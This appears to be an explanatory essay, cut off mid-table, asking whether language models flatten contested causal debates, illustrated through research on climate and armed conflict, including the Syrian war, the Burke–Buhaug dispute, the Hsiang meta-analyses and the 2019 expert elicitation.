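# Do language models reduce contested causal debates to a single cause? The case of climate and conflict

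## What does it mean to flatten a causal debate?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many people's questions about science, including questions that scientists have not settled. Where researchers disagree, a good answer has to convey the disagreement, but a short, fluent answer can easily leave it out. Research on climate and war offers a case to study. For about two decades, political scientists, economists and geographers have argued over whether drought, heat and other climatic stresses make armed conflict more likely, and if so, by how much and through what chain of events. Their most famous example is Syria, which suffered a severe drought a few years before its civil war began in 2011.

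Suppose someone asks a model, "Did climate change cause the war in Syria?" Here are three answers it might give, all invented for illustration.

> Yes. Climate change brought a record drought, farmers lost their crops and crowded into the cities, and the strain there set off the uprising.

> The war had many causes: decades of repression, unemployment, sectarian tension, the example of the Arab Spring, and a drought that climate change made worse.

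Researchers dispute this. Repression, economic policy and the uprisings in neighbouring countries all figure in accounts of the war. Some researchers argue that warming worsened the drought and that the drought added to the unrest by driving farmers into the cities. Others have checked each step and found the evidence weak.

The answer that begins "Yes" is a single-cause account, meaning that it gives one factor nearly all the weight and treats the others as background. The list of five causes avoids that problem, but it presents the drought and the repression as equally accepted causes and leaves out the specialists' years-long dispute over whether the drought belongs on the list at all. The answer that begins "Researchers dispute this" includes both the causes and the dispute about them.

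A research literature is contested when competent specialists still defend incompatible conclusions. Flattening it means leaving out competing causes, stated uncertainty, or expert disagreement when reporting it. An answer can leave out one of these and keep the others. For example, an answer that only lists five causes omits the disagreement among experts. An answer could also say that one camp has proved a link between climate and conflict and another has disproved it, which reports the disagreement but omits each camp's doubts about its own results.

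Uncertainty is different from disagreement, though the two are easily confused. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) reports the judgements of eleven specialists, collected through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Each expert estimated how much of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the last century climate had influenced, giving a middle figure, a very low one and a very high one. The gap between an expert's low and high figures shows that expert's uncertainty, while the spread of middle figures across the group, from 3% to 20%, shows disagreement. Every expert's range included 10%. A model could therefore answer "about 10%" with some justification, but that answer would leave out both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

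(There is an opposite error, false balance, which presents a settled matter as open or a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one.)

### What "cause" can mean

Some of the dispute over Syria comes from the word "cause". *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (Selby, Dahi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four claims about climate's role: that it was the final spark, the primary cause, a significant contributor, or a contributor of unspecified weight. Selby and colleagues find several of these in a single influential paper by the climatologist Colin Kelley and colleagues, which says the drought had "a catalytic effect" and calls it a possible "primary factor" and a possible "substantial factor". The claim of unspecified weight can't be refuted, even by evidence against the stronger claims, because nobody can show that a drought contributed nothing to a war.

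In Scientific American's *Climate Change Hastened Syria's Civil War*, a report on the same research, Kelley is more careful, stating that severe droughts can contribute to civil unrest but not cause it. But *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as something without which, other conditions being fixed, the case would not have occurred or would have occurred later. By that definition, anything that contributes is a cause. Kelley is presumably denying that drought is a *sufficient* cause, the paper's term for a complete set of conditions that inevitably produces the effect. So "no, the drought did not cause the war" and "yes, the drought was a cause" can express the same belief, and anyone who scores a model on its yes or no will be misled.

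Causal claims also differ in whether they concern a pattern or an event. A pattern usually involves probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the central idea is that a cause changes the probability of its effect, and the simplest version has C causing E when

P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

Smoking causes lung cancer in this sense, although many smokers never get it. But the formula is incomplete, because a falling barometer also raises the probability of a storm without causing one. Low air pressure causes both. Much of the argument in the statistical research on conflict is about how to rule out common causes of this kind.

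The question about Syria concerns a single event, and the natural test is whether the war would have happened without the drought. A causal claim can be true of one event but false in general, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. Conversely, a researcher can consistently hold that drought raises the risk of civil war across many countries and that it played no part in Syria. The test also has exceptions. The entry describes an accidental morphine overdose that kills a dying patient before the disease can. The overdose caused the death, although the patient would have died without it. Similarly, drought could have been among the causes of the war as it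 actually unfolded, even if repression would have brought about a war anyway.

People also sort causes into triggers and background conditions. When a struck match lights, we credit the striking and ignore the oxygen, though the match needed both. The philosopher David Lewis called this sorting "invidious discrimination", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists from Venus, where the air has no oxygen, might well name the oxygen. Others reply that the choice follows a rule, since we tend to name what is abnormal and leave out what is normal. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the two views can be reconciled, because the choice looks capricious only until one knows what the speaker is trying to find out. A drought is an abnormal event with a date, while a weak state is a condition that existed for years before the war.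 A short answer could therefore easily name the drought as "the" cause, even without evidence for singling it out.

### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

Causes interact when the effect of one depends on the presence of another. Suppose that drought leads to war only where the state is weak, and that a weak state goes to war only during a drought. A country with both goes to war. Removing either cause would have prevented the war, so each accounts for 100% of it, and the shares correctly add up to 200%. *The causal pie model* applies this idea from epidemiology to biology, and gives the example of a household light, where the bulb, wire, switch, grid and power source each account for 100% of the light, for a total of 500%.

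The same is true of less tidy cases. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the rate in the last group would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of its cases. Without alcohol, it would fall to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases required both smoking and alcohol.

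They also describe a case in which critics got this arithmetic wrong. In the 1970s, US government scientists proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that too little was left over for work. The objection fails because one case can have several causes. A model makes the same mistake if it takes an estimate that climate has influenced up to 20% of conflict risk to mean that politics and economics account for only the other 80%, when they may well have contributed to all of the risk.

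Interaction can also help explain why studies disagree. If, as before, drought always causes war in weak states and never in strong ones, a hundred drought-stricken countries will have ten wars when ten of them are weak and fifty wars when fifty are weak. The measured effect of drought is five times as large in the second case, even though the mechanism is the same. Two research teams with different samples of countries could therefore report very different effects and both be right.

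The factor that explains most of the variation is also not necessarily the best one to act on. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that leads to intellectual disability in people who eat a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so genes explain virtually all of the difference between those who fall ill and those who do not, but doctors prevent the disability by changing the diet. Similarly, in a region where every state is weak, drought might explain most of the difference between places at war and places at peace, even though stronger institutions would prevent the wars.

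### What the researchers disagree about

Summarizing a dispute as "experts disagree" is inadequate without explaining what they disagree about. Researchers who study climate and conflict disagree about at least four things.

One disputed question is whether climate affects conflict at all. Selby and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the field had no consensus on whether civil conflict is in any way related to climatic variables. Two years later, the eleven experts questioned by Mach and colleagues agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but that other drivers had mattered much more. Their agreement is significant because they included past opponents in the debate. But the organisers looked for scholars with experience of comparative and replicable empirical work, and neither Selby nor his co-author Mike Hulme was on the panel. The agreement is therefore good evidence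 of what scholars who accept the statistical approach believe.

People who agree that an effect exists can still disagree about its size. An expert who estimates 3% and an expert who estimates 20% would both answer "yes" when asked whether climate matters, so a model's summary that includes only the "yes" leaves out a nearly sevenfold difference between their estimates.

Researchers also disagree about how climate might lead to violence. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, separates direct pathways, such as heat that makes people more aggressive or competition for scarce water and land, from indirect ones that run through economic hardship and migration. The experts on the 2019 panel had low confidence in all the mechanisms they considered. Scarcity can also reduce violence, if it prompts neighbours to share water fairly or leaves people too busy finding food to fight.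 *Climate change and violence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that each link in a causal chain needs its own evidence. Whether a drought that cuts the food supply causes hunger is a separate question from whether hunger causes unrest, and the two call for different policies. An answer that describes the chain without noting doubts about its links omits this disagreement, even if it hedges about the outcome.

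Finally, some researchers doubt that the question is well posed. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, welcomed the expert panel's work but objected that it had asked about climate in the broadest sense, including natural droughts and El Niño, so its figures reveal little about *human-caused* climate change. Dahm found that most climate indicators in conflict studies capture variability rather than climate change. Salehyan (2014), in *Climate change and conflict*, warns that scholars measure both "climate" and "conflict" so differently that their results often cannot be compared. Selby goes further in *Positivist climate conflict research*, arguing that the correlations rest on coding and causal assumptions that range "from the arbitrary to the untenable". *The missing subject* even treats the whole debate over whether climate change leads to conflict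 as a product of imperial habits of thought about the Global South. A model that sorts researchers into "yes" and "no" cannot represent either of these last two arguments, whether or not one accepts them.

Human-caused warming is not in dispute here. Selby, who rejects the Syrian claim, calls climate change "a very real challenge" in Truthdig's *Climate-Related Drought Didn't Cause Syrian War, Study Finds*. A model that treated doubts about climate's role in the war as doubts about warming would make a much worse error than flattening the debate.

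### How a language model comes to its answer

Flattening could enter at any of several stages in a language model's training and use. The model is first trained to predict text. At each point in an enormous quantity of writing, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. In a second phase, called post-training, developers show the model good answers, or reward it for answers that human raters or other models score highly. This affects the length, tone and caution of its answers. When someone asks a question, the model writes its answer token by token. Many products also let it search the web first, in which case the answer depends on the pages it retrieves as well as on its training.

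A language model trained on the report of an experiment has access to what the experimenters learned by intervening. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the prediction stage that models learn which words go together, cannot infer causal structures, and so tend to treat correlations as causes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the more useful point that large bodies of text already contain people's causal descriptions, and that language models have begun to draw on them. It adds that people tell stories that impose coherence on complex events, and often find it easier to explain an outcome afterwards than to predict it. Almost everything written that links the drought to the war in Syria dates from after the war began, so models learn from explanations made in hindsight, including ones that simplify the events.

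### Why climate and conflict is a useful test

To tell whether a model has flattened a debate, one needs to know what the debate looks like. The debate over climate and conflict is better documented than most. Hendrix and O'Laughlin (2019), in *In Search of Consensus on Climate-Conflict Links*, count hundreds of articles and working papers, with findings "all over the map". In 2009 the economist Marshall Burke and colleagues published "Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa", and a year later the political scientist Halvard Buhaug published "Climate not to blame for African civil wars" in the same journal. Both later joined the 2019 panel, whose members, writing in New Security Beat, place them among the most vocal of the past opponents. Numerical judgements from all eleven members have been published.

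There is also a popular story, which is simpler than the research. Politicians and defence planners call climate change a threat multiplier, something that worsens existing risks of conflict, and Syria became their standard illustration. Selby and colleagues quote Barack Obama, John Kerry and the then Prince Charles to this effect, and note that Kelley's paper became one of the climate studies most cited in the media. Selby, Daoust and Hoffmann (2022), in *Introduction*, describe a public "common sense" about climate and security that rests on weak or at best contested evidence. They are parties to the dispute, so one should discount their assessment a little.

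But hardly anyone on either side defends the single-cause account. Kelley's own team wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Was climate change a factor leading to Syria's civil war?* (2015) that civil unrest "can never have a simple or unique cause", and their critics agree that nobody seriously believes drought and climate change alone produced the war. A model that names only the drought therefore gives an answer that neither side of the scientific debate holds.

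## How strong is the statistical link between climate and conflict?

In a 2009 paper, Marshall Burke and four colleagues compared temperatures in sub-Saharan Africa with the region's civil wars from 1981 to 2002 and found more war in warmer years. They then used climate models to project about 54% more armed conflict by 2030, which would mean 393,000 extra battle deaths if future wars are as deadly as recent ones (quoted in Blattman 2009, *Climate change and civil war*). Buhaug published a rebuttal the next year, and the two camps have argued ever since, mostly about method.

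### Comparing a place with itself

Norway is cold and peaceful, while Nigeria is hot and has had a good deal of conflict. We can learn almost nothing about the effect of heat from this contrast, because the two countries also differ in wealth, history and institutions, and nobody could measure every difference that matters. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, use this example to explain why they reject studies that only compare places with one another. They accept studies that compare the same place, such as Nigeria, in hotter and cooler years. Nobody in Nigeria decides which years will be hot, so the weather acts somewhat like a randomly assigned treatment.

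In practice researchers combine many places and estimate an equation of this form:

conflict(i, t) = b × climate(i, t) + m(i) + q(t) + error(i, t)

Here i is the place and t is the year. The term m(i), called a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each place. It accounts for whatever makes that place more or less violent on average, including things nobody has measured. The term q(t) accounts for whatever affects all places in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War. Some researchers replace q(t) with a trend line, which may differ from place to place. Researchers want to estimate b, the change in conflict that accompanies one extra unit of heat or rain.

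A degree of heat and a millimetre of rain are not comparable, so the last step is to express b as an effect per standard deviation (SD), the typical size of a year's departure from the local average.

effect per SD = b × SD of the climate variable ÷ average conflict risk

As an invented example, suppose one extra degree adds 0.4 percentage points to a country's yearly risk of war, which averages 2%, and the standard deviation (SD) of its temperature is half a degree. A one-SD rise in temperature then adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, so the effect is 10% of the average risk per SD.

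When warming is measured in standard deviations (SDs), the same rise in temperature looks larger in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from year to year and one SD is a small fraction of a degree. Hsiang and colleagues expected almost all inhabited places to warm by more than 2 SDs by 2050, and some tropical regions by more than 4.

### The argument over African civil wars

One early objection was that temperature and war in Africa had both been rising, so they would seem related even if they were not. Satyanath, Burke and colleagues (2010) rejected this objection in *Reply to Sutton et al*, along with the complaint that small changes to the model altered the result. Buhaug (2010) raised a broader challenge in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*, trying many versions of the analysis with other measures of drought, heat and civil war. The paper concluded that climate variability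 predicts armed conflict poorly, and attributed Africa's civil wars instead to the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, weak economies and the collapse of the Cold War system.

*The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* groups the criticisms of Burke's team into four: that it left out the Sahel, counted only the deadliest years as war, studied two decades in which heat and conflict happened to rise together, and relied on country fixed effects.

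*Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010) answered most of Buhaug's criticisms within weeks, and its position on fixed effects is stronger than his. Hotter countries tend to be poorer and less democratic. Dropping the fixed effects, as Buhaug did in some models, therefore risks attributing to temperature what is due to wealth or democracy, as a direct comparison of Norway and Nigeria would.

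They also objected to Buhaug's control variables, which included the previous year's income. Suppose that heat leads to war by ruining harvests and making people poorer. A model that compares only years with equal income then excludes this effect, and b shrinks towards zero even though heat matters. Economists call such a variable a "bad control". Income is also partly a result of war, since investors may pull out when they see one coming.

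Fixed effects also have a drawback, which Burke and colleagues acknowledge. They absorb every lasting trait of a country, which makes it hard to estimate how much traits such as stable democracy matter. Buhaug and Burke could therefore both be right, because politics could explain which countries have civil wars while heat affects when they have them. Hsiang and colleagues later illustrated this with crime. The number of police on the street may help predict which days have more crime in New York City, even though North Dakota has less crime than the city because fewer people live there.

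The reply is less convincing on what counts as a war. Burke's team had counted years with more than 1,000 battle deaths. When they lowered the threshold to 25, they too found a weaker relationship with temperature. They answered that small conflicts are a different question, and that policymakers care most about large wars. That is reasonable, but it limits the finding to years of very heavy fighting, while the original title, "Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa", suggests a broader one.

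*Climate robustly linked to African civil war*, the team's letter to the journal, concedes Buhaug's point that the link looks much weaker after 2002. When the team extended the data to 2008, they could not distinguish the relationship in 2003–2008 from zero. Six years with few large wars is a small sample, but African economies had also changed, with income per head growing six times as fast as before. The weaker link undermines the projection for 2030 more than the historical finding, because the projection assumed that Africans would go on responding to heat as they had in the 1980s and 1990s.

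Buhaug and Burke's team hardly disagreed about the main cause of war, despite their heated exchange and what their papers' titles suggest. Pielke (2010) quotes Buhaug's conclusion that "the primary causes of civil war are political, not environmental". He also quotes Burke's team denying that they had ever called temperature the only or even the primary determinant.

### Pooling sixty studies

By 2013 there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Hsiang and colleagues gathered 60 studies based on 45 sets of conflict data, and reanalysed some of them with the fixed-effects design. For modern conflict between groups, which included land invasions in Brazil, riots in India and civil wars in Africa, the median of 21 estimates was 13.6% more conflict per SD. This is the source of the much-quoted "14%". For violence between individuals,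 such as assault, the median of 11 estimates was 3.9%.

They also computed a weighted average, which gives more weight to more precise studies. The precision of a study depends on its standard error (SE), roughly the amount by which its estimate would typically miss through chance alone. If study k has estimate b(k), then

w(k) = 1 ÷ SE(k)²

pooled effect = sum of w(k) × b(k) ÷ sum of w(k)

SE of the pooled effect = 1 ÷ √(sum of w(k))

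For example, suppose one study finds an effect of 20% with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and another finds 5% with a standard error of 2.5. The second gets 16 times the weight, so the pooled effect is 5.9%, whereas a plain average would be 12.5%. For intergroup conflict, Hsiang and colleagues estimated an effect of 11.1% with a standard error of 1.3, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8.6% to 13.6%. For temperature alone, the estimate was 13.2%.

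The formula is easiest to interpret if every study measures the same effect, but heat may provoke riots in poor farming districts and do nothing in rich cities. In that case, the true effects vary from study to study around a mean, with standard deviation τ (tau). Researchers usually change the weights to 1 ÷ (SE(k)² + τ²) to account for this, which makes the weights more equal. The result is then the average effect across the settings that researchers happened to study, which may not be the effect in any particular country.

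Hsiang and colleagues estimated that τ, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, was two-thirds of the mean for intergroup conflict, or roughly 7 percentage points around an average of 11%. They put 90% of the distribution of study results between −5% and 32%, with about a tenth of the distribution below zero. Even if the average effect is very probably between 8.6% and 13.6%, the effect in the next country someone studies could be close to zero or three times the average.

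### What 14% more conflict amounts to

All of these are relative increases. If a country has a 2% chance of civil war in an ordinary year, a 14% rise takes the risk to 2% × 1.14 = 2.28%, an increase of 0.28 percentage points, or one additional war in about 360 such years. Someone who adds the 14 to the 2 will get 16%, about seven times the correct figure.

Specialists can also blur the difference between percent and percentage points. Burke and colleagues wrote in their 2010 reply that, with Buhaug's climate data, one degree of warming brought "a greater than 10% increase" in the risk of conflict, about double their earlier estimate. That earlier estimate had implied 54% more conflict by 2030. Warming of about one degree could not produce a 54% increase at 5% per degree, so the per-degree figures must be percentage points. A language model that repeated the 2010 sentence as written would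 badly understate the claimed effect.

A small absolute change may still matter. Hsiang and colleagues point out that a normally distributed climate variable stays within a range of 4 SDs 95% of the time. Even an effect of 3% per SD would therefore produce a 12% difference in risk between the two ends of that range.

### One effect, or many?

The meta-analysis drew a sharp response from 26 researchers, including several whose own studies it had pooled. Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, made three objections. Many of the pooled studies used overlapping African data, so they were not independent, and the average looked more precise than it was. The studies also measured very different things, and the critics compared pooling them to averaging the prices of apples and oranges. Finally, Hsiang's team had taken a single climate measure from each study,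 in many cases the one with the strongest effect, and had left out later papers that revisited old results. For the country-level link between rainfall and civil war, the team used one peer-reviewed paper from 2004. Two of its three authors had since conceded that the effect disappears when the data extend into the 2000s.

The critics then reran the meta-analysis with their own changes. The supplement to *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug 2014) reports how each change affects the result.

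| Version of the analysis | Median effect per SD | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 11.0% | −2.7% to 27.3% |
| Civil conflict only | 9.7% | −5.9% to 30.5% |
| Omitted climate measures added | 7.6% | −5.2% to 20.8% |
| Previous year's climate throughout | −0.1% | −12.3% to 22.9% |
| All three changes | 3.5% | −13.1% to 23.4% |
| All three, but with the same year's climate | 7.4% | −6.1% to 24.0% |

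The choice of year matters most. Buhaug's team used the previous year's climate so that the cause came before the effect. A drought in July cannot explain a war that began in January, and rebels need time to organise. But a lag of a full year may be too long if heat triggers conflict immediately. The supplement concedes that there is no single right way to model this. The change also removed two studies that had reported large effects of temperature or drought, because the critics did not have the data for them.

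Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, accused the critics of statistical and coding errors. They said the critics' program dropped a large temperature effect because it searched for a variable called "ti" when its name was "TI". Their most important charge was that the critics had tested whether the average effect was zero using the ranges in the table's last column, which describe how widely the effects are spread. They gave the example of a hundred people aged 1 to 100, whose average age is 50.5, with a confidence interval of about 45 to 56. Most of these people are between 4 and 96, but that does not mean the average might be 4.

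They are right that a wide spread is no evidence that the average is zero, and the critics should not have treated it as such. But the spread matters for predicting what a hot year will do in a particular country, and on that question it is more honest to give the wide ranges.

After correcting what they considered errors, but keeping the critics' choice of studies and one-year lag, Hsiang's team estimated an effect of 3.9% per standard deviation, with a standard error of 1.7. Adding the effects of the same year's and the previous year's climate gave 4.1%. Although each side accused the other of distorting the evidence, these averages for civil conflict were close to the critics' 3.5%. Hsiang's team called the effect statistically significant, while the critics called it indistinguishable from zero. Hsiang and colleagues also said that 4.1% agreed with their original finding. It has the same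 sign, but is well under half of the original 11.1%. For temperature alone, however, their combined estimate was 11.2%, close to the original 13.2%.

Hsiang and colleagues reply that the 2013 paper had already tested the effect of overlapping data, and that the average would remain significant even if every pair of studies were correlated at 0.7. To address the charge of selective inclusion, they added imaginary missing studies, each a copy of the most negative result in their sample. That result came from *Climate Wars?*, a study of drought and civil war in Africa by Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug. Twenty copies lowered the average only to 8.2%, and it took more than 80 to make it insignificant.

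The number 80 is less impressive than it sounds because a precision-weighted average gives imprecise studies little weight, and the copied study was too imprecise to rule out an effect of 10% per SD, according to the 2013 paper's table. Missing studies with precise estimates near zero would have pulled the average down much faster. The test makes it unlikely that selection alone produced the positive result, but it is weaker evidence on whether selection made the effect look larger than it is.

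### Heat or rain, riots or rebellions

Temperature gives the more consistent results. All 27 modern estimates in the 2013 paper linked warmer conditions with more conflict. If the studies were independent and heat had no effect, the probability of that would be about 1 in 134 million. They are not independent, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still a poor explanation. Selection is a better one. Half of the estimates also turned negative in the critics' lagged version, so the agreement depends partly on which year's temperature is used.

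The evidence on rainfall is messier, partly because researchers disagree about what to measure. Some test whether less rain brings violence, while others test whether unusual rain does, wet or dry. Buhaug's supplement cites a study of India that linked riots to falling rainfall and a study of Africa that found somewhat more violence in periods of abundant rain. The meta-analysis counted both as evidence that climate increases conflict. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* adds that yearly totals can conceal a link, because the same annual rainfall can come at the right or wrong time for crops. Rain can also help fighters directly. Xie, Hao and colleagues, in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, describe rebels who live off well-watered land, and cattle raiders who hide in thick vegetation while the rain washes away their tracks.

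The link also depends on the kind of violence. Xie and colleagues report a growing consensus that drought raises the risk of communal violence and riots more than the risk of full-scale civil war. Burke's team had found roughly the reverse for heat in Africa, where temperature predicted large wars better than small ones. A model's answer that "climate change increases conflict" merges these two findings into one.

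### The estimates shrink

In *Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) repeated the analysis with 55 studies and again found a large effect of temperature, with intergroup conflict rising 11.3% per standard deviation (SD). The literature then roughly doubled, and in 2024 the same three economists and Joel Ferguson published an update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*. It confirms that extreme climate is linked to more violence but finds smaller average effects than before. In a talk with the same title, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) report a median increase in intergroup conflict of 5% per SD of temperature, based on 47 studies, and say the effects are about half as large as before. A 5% increase would raise a baseline risk of 2% to 2.1%.

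Sources report even this number differently. *Does climate change cause conflict*, from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, summarises the same update as finding an increase of about 2.5% for a moderate worsening of climate conditions. Those conditions include rainfall as well as heat, which may explain the difference.

The critics of 2014 could fairly say that the fall in the estimates is what one would expect if the first sample had favoured strong results. But the effect itself may also have weakened. *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) studied Africa from 1989 to 2019 and found that higher national income greatly dampens the effect of temperature on conflict. That would fit the weaker link after 2002, when African incomes were rising. Both explanations may be true. A model that answers "14%" today is quoting a real paper, but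 the same researchers have since cut that estimate by more than half.

The newest work goes beyond estimating the average effect. In *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa*, Ferguson, Burke and colleagues model a loop in which conflict slows economic growth and slow growth causes more conflict. They estimate that under high emissions, climate change may raise the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points, with about 82% of the increase coming from the loop. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.2 to 13.0 points, so the 5.1 figure is misleading without it.

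### Is a hot year like a hotter climate?

Nearly all of these numbers are about weather, but people usually want to know about climate change, and it is a large step from one to the other. The standard design removes long-term trends to isolate the effect of unusual years, so it also removes the slow warming that the projections are about.

People can respond to a slow change in ways they cannot respond to a sudden one. A farmer who loses one harvest to heat may have no good options that year. Over thirty years, the same farmer might plant different crops or move to a city, which would make the long-run effect on conflict smaller. Or the farmer might survive the first bad year on savings and have nothing left for the fifth, which would make the long-run effect larger. The IGC essay makes the general point that adaptation and repeated shocks could push the risk of conflict in either direction.

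Hsiang and colleagues anticipated the objection, noting that much of the evidence comes from Africa and the tropics, where people have had the longest time to adapt to heat, yet heat still seems to matter there. They also cited slower changes in the distant past, such as the long droughts around the fall of Angkor and of the Maya cities. This evidence is weaker, because several of the historical studies used no statistical test, and researchers are more likely to examine the climate of a civilisation that collapsed than of one that did not. A better argument, from the 2025 talk, is that estimates covering longer periods and more lags tend to be larger, the opposite of what one would expect if people adapted quickly.

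This makes it risky to assume that adaptation will solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the yearly estimates apply to long-term warming. A decade of unusual heat is different from a permanent shift beyond anything in a country's records. The African link weakened after 2002, which shows that a society's response to heat can change within a few years. Hsiang and colleagues themselves urged caution in applying their estimates to future warming.

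Projections depend heavily on the choice of estimate. Multiplying the 2013 estimate for temperature, 13.2% per SD, by 2 to 4 SDs of warming gives 26% to 53% more intergroup conflict. The IGC essay multiplies 2.5% by the same range and gets 5% to 10%. Both calculations assume that people will respond to the third SD of warming as they did to the first.

### What the two camps accept

Neither camp thinks climate is the main cause of war, and Buhaug and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their criticism did not mean climate has *no* influence. Both accept that the effect varies from place to place and that nobody has established how it works. Xie and colleagues, whose review includes work by both camps, conclude that most experts and studies now support the view that climate change raises the risk of violent conflict, though it is usually not the most important driver.

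They still dispute how much the missing mechanism matters. Hsiang and colleagues compare the link between climate and conflict to the one between smoking and lung cancer, which statisticians found decades before anyone could explain it in detail. The comparison is fair but limited, because smoking causes cancer in much the same way everywhere, and the mechanisms of conflict may vary more. In India, one study found that riots followed poor rains even in districts where dams supplied irrigation, which suggests that lost farm income was not the only cause. In Indonesia, according to the 2025 talk, poor rains triggered conflict except where local irrigation was good.

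If the mechanism differs that much between two countries, the critics have good reason to doubt that an average across all countries is worth computing. Hsiang's camp reasonably replies that an average can be useful even when the effects behind it vary, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast about one country.

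## How do researchers weigh climate against other causes of war?

An estimate that a hot year raises the risk of conflict by 5% does not show whether climate matters more or less than poverty, bad government or a recent war. Poverty and bad government change slowly, so researchers who only compare a country with itself over time learn little about their effects. In the 2019 expert elicitation, Katharine Mach of Stanford University and her colleagues instead asked specialists to compare the causes themselves.

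### Eleven experts and sixteen causes

Mach and colleagues considered about 65 scholars, invited 12 and recruited 11. They interviewed each for six to eight hours. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so the interviewers asked about extreme possibilities first. According to PRIO's *A new approach to assessing the climate-conflict relationship*, they also asked the experts to imagine being wrong and explain how that could be. The 11 experts then met for two days, after which each could revise their estimates.

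Each of the eleven experts ranked the six most influential causes of conflict from a list of 16, with six points for first place and one for sixth. Low socioeconomic development, a weak state, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence scored highest. All eleven experts chose low socioeconomic development, while only two put climate among their six. Climate ranked first on a second list, of the causes whose influence is most uncertain.

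The experts also judged how often climate had acted through each of the other causes, and thought it had seldom done so through the four most powerful. A state is usually weak because of its colonial history and politics, and rarely because of its rainfall. Climate affects economic shocks and countries' dependence on natural resources much more, but the experts ranked both well below the top four.

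In the panel's much-quoted estimate of 3% to 20% of conflict risk, "risk" means probability multiplied by consequences, so a drought that makes a war longer or deadlier counts, even if the war would have started anyway. A second set of answers gives a much less tidy picture. The interviewers asked in what share of past conflicts climate had raised the risk, lowered it, or made a negligible difference, and computed two measures:

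climate sensitivity = (I + D) ÷ T

increase–decrease ratio = I ÷ (I + D)

Expert 8 estimated that climate raised the risk of violence in 45% of conflicts and lowered it in 25%. Adding the two shares gives a sensitivity of 70%, and dividing the first share by that sum gives a ratio of 0.64. This expert thought that climate had mattered in most conflicts, and that in more than a third of those it had made violence less likely or less severe. Expert 7 put the two shares at 5% and zero, for a sensitivity of 5%.

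They disagreed even more about the future. The table adds up the published figures for moderate and substantial increases in risk.

| | Past conflicts in which climate raised the risk | Chance that 2°C of warming raises the risk | Chance that 4°C raises the risk | Chance that 4°C raises it substantially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 5 | 23% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Expert 7 | 5% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
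| Expert 8 | 45% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Expert 9 | 5% | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Expert 11 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Average of all eleven | 18% | 44% | 61% | 26% |

Experts 7 and 9 agree about the past but hardly at all about the future. Expert 11 was certain that 2°C of warming would raise the risk of conflict, while Expert 9 thought it very unlikely. Mach and colleagues write that the experts agree further climate change "will amplify conflict risk". All eleven did think an increase more likely than a decrease, but four of them also thought that even 4°C of warming would probably make a negligible difference.

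Some experts revised their answers considerably after the group meeting. Expert 7 raised their estimate of the chance of a substantial increase at 4°C from 10% to 40%, and Expert 6 lowered theirs from 50% to 33%. Mach and colleagues call the revisions modest, which is true of most of them. The question was also hypothetical, because it concerned the effect of that much warming on societies with today's wealth and governments. The 26% is therefore not a forecast for the end of the century, when societies may be richer or poorer.

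Much of this did not reach the public. Stanford University's *Does climate change cause armed conflict?*, which announced the study, begins by stating that conflict risk "is expected to increase substantially" as temperatures climb. In the elicitation, "substantial" meant severe and widespread impacts. No expert put the probability of that outcome at 4°C above 50%, and the average estimate was about one in four.

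The experts estimated a 67% chance that investment in conflict prevention could reduce the climate-related part of the risk for conflicts to date, and a 57% chance that it could do so in a world 4°C warmer.

### What the IPCC concluded, and how confidently

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, attaches a confidence level to most of its findings, based on how strong the evidence is and how much specialists agree about it. The *Summary for Policymakers* of its latest full assessment of climate impacts (Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes five statements about violent conflict.

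| Period | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
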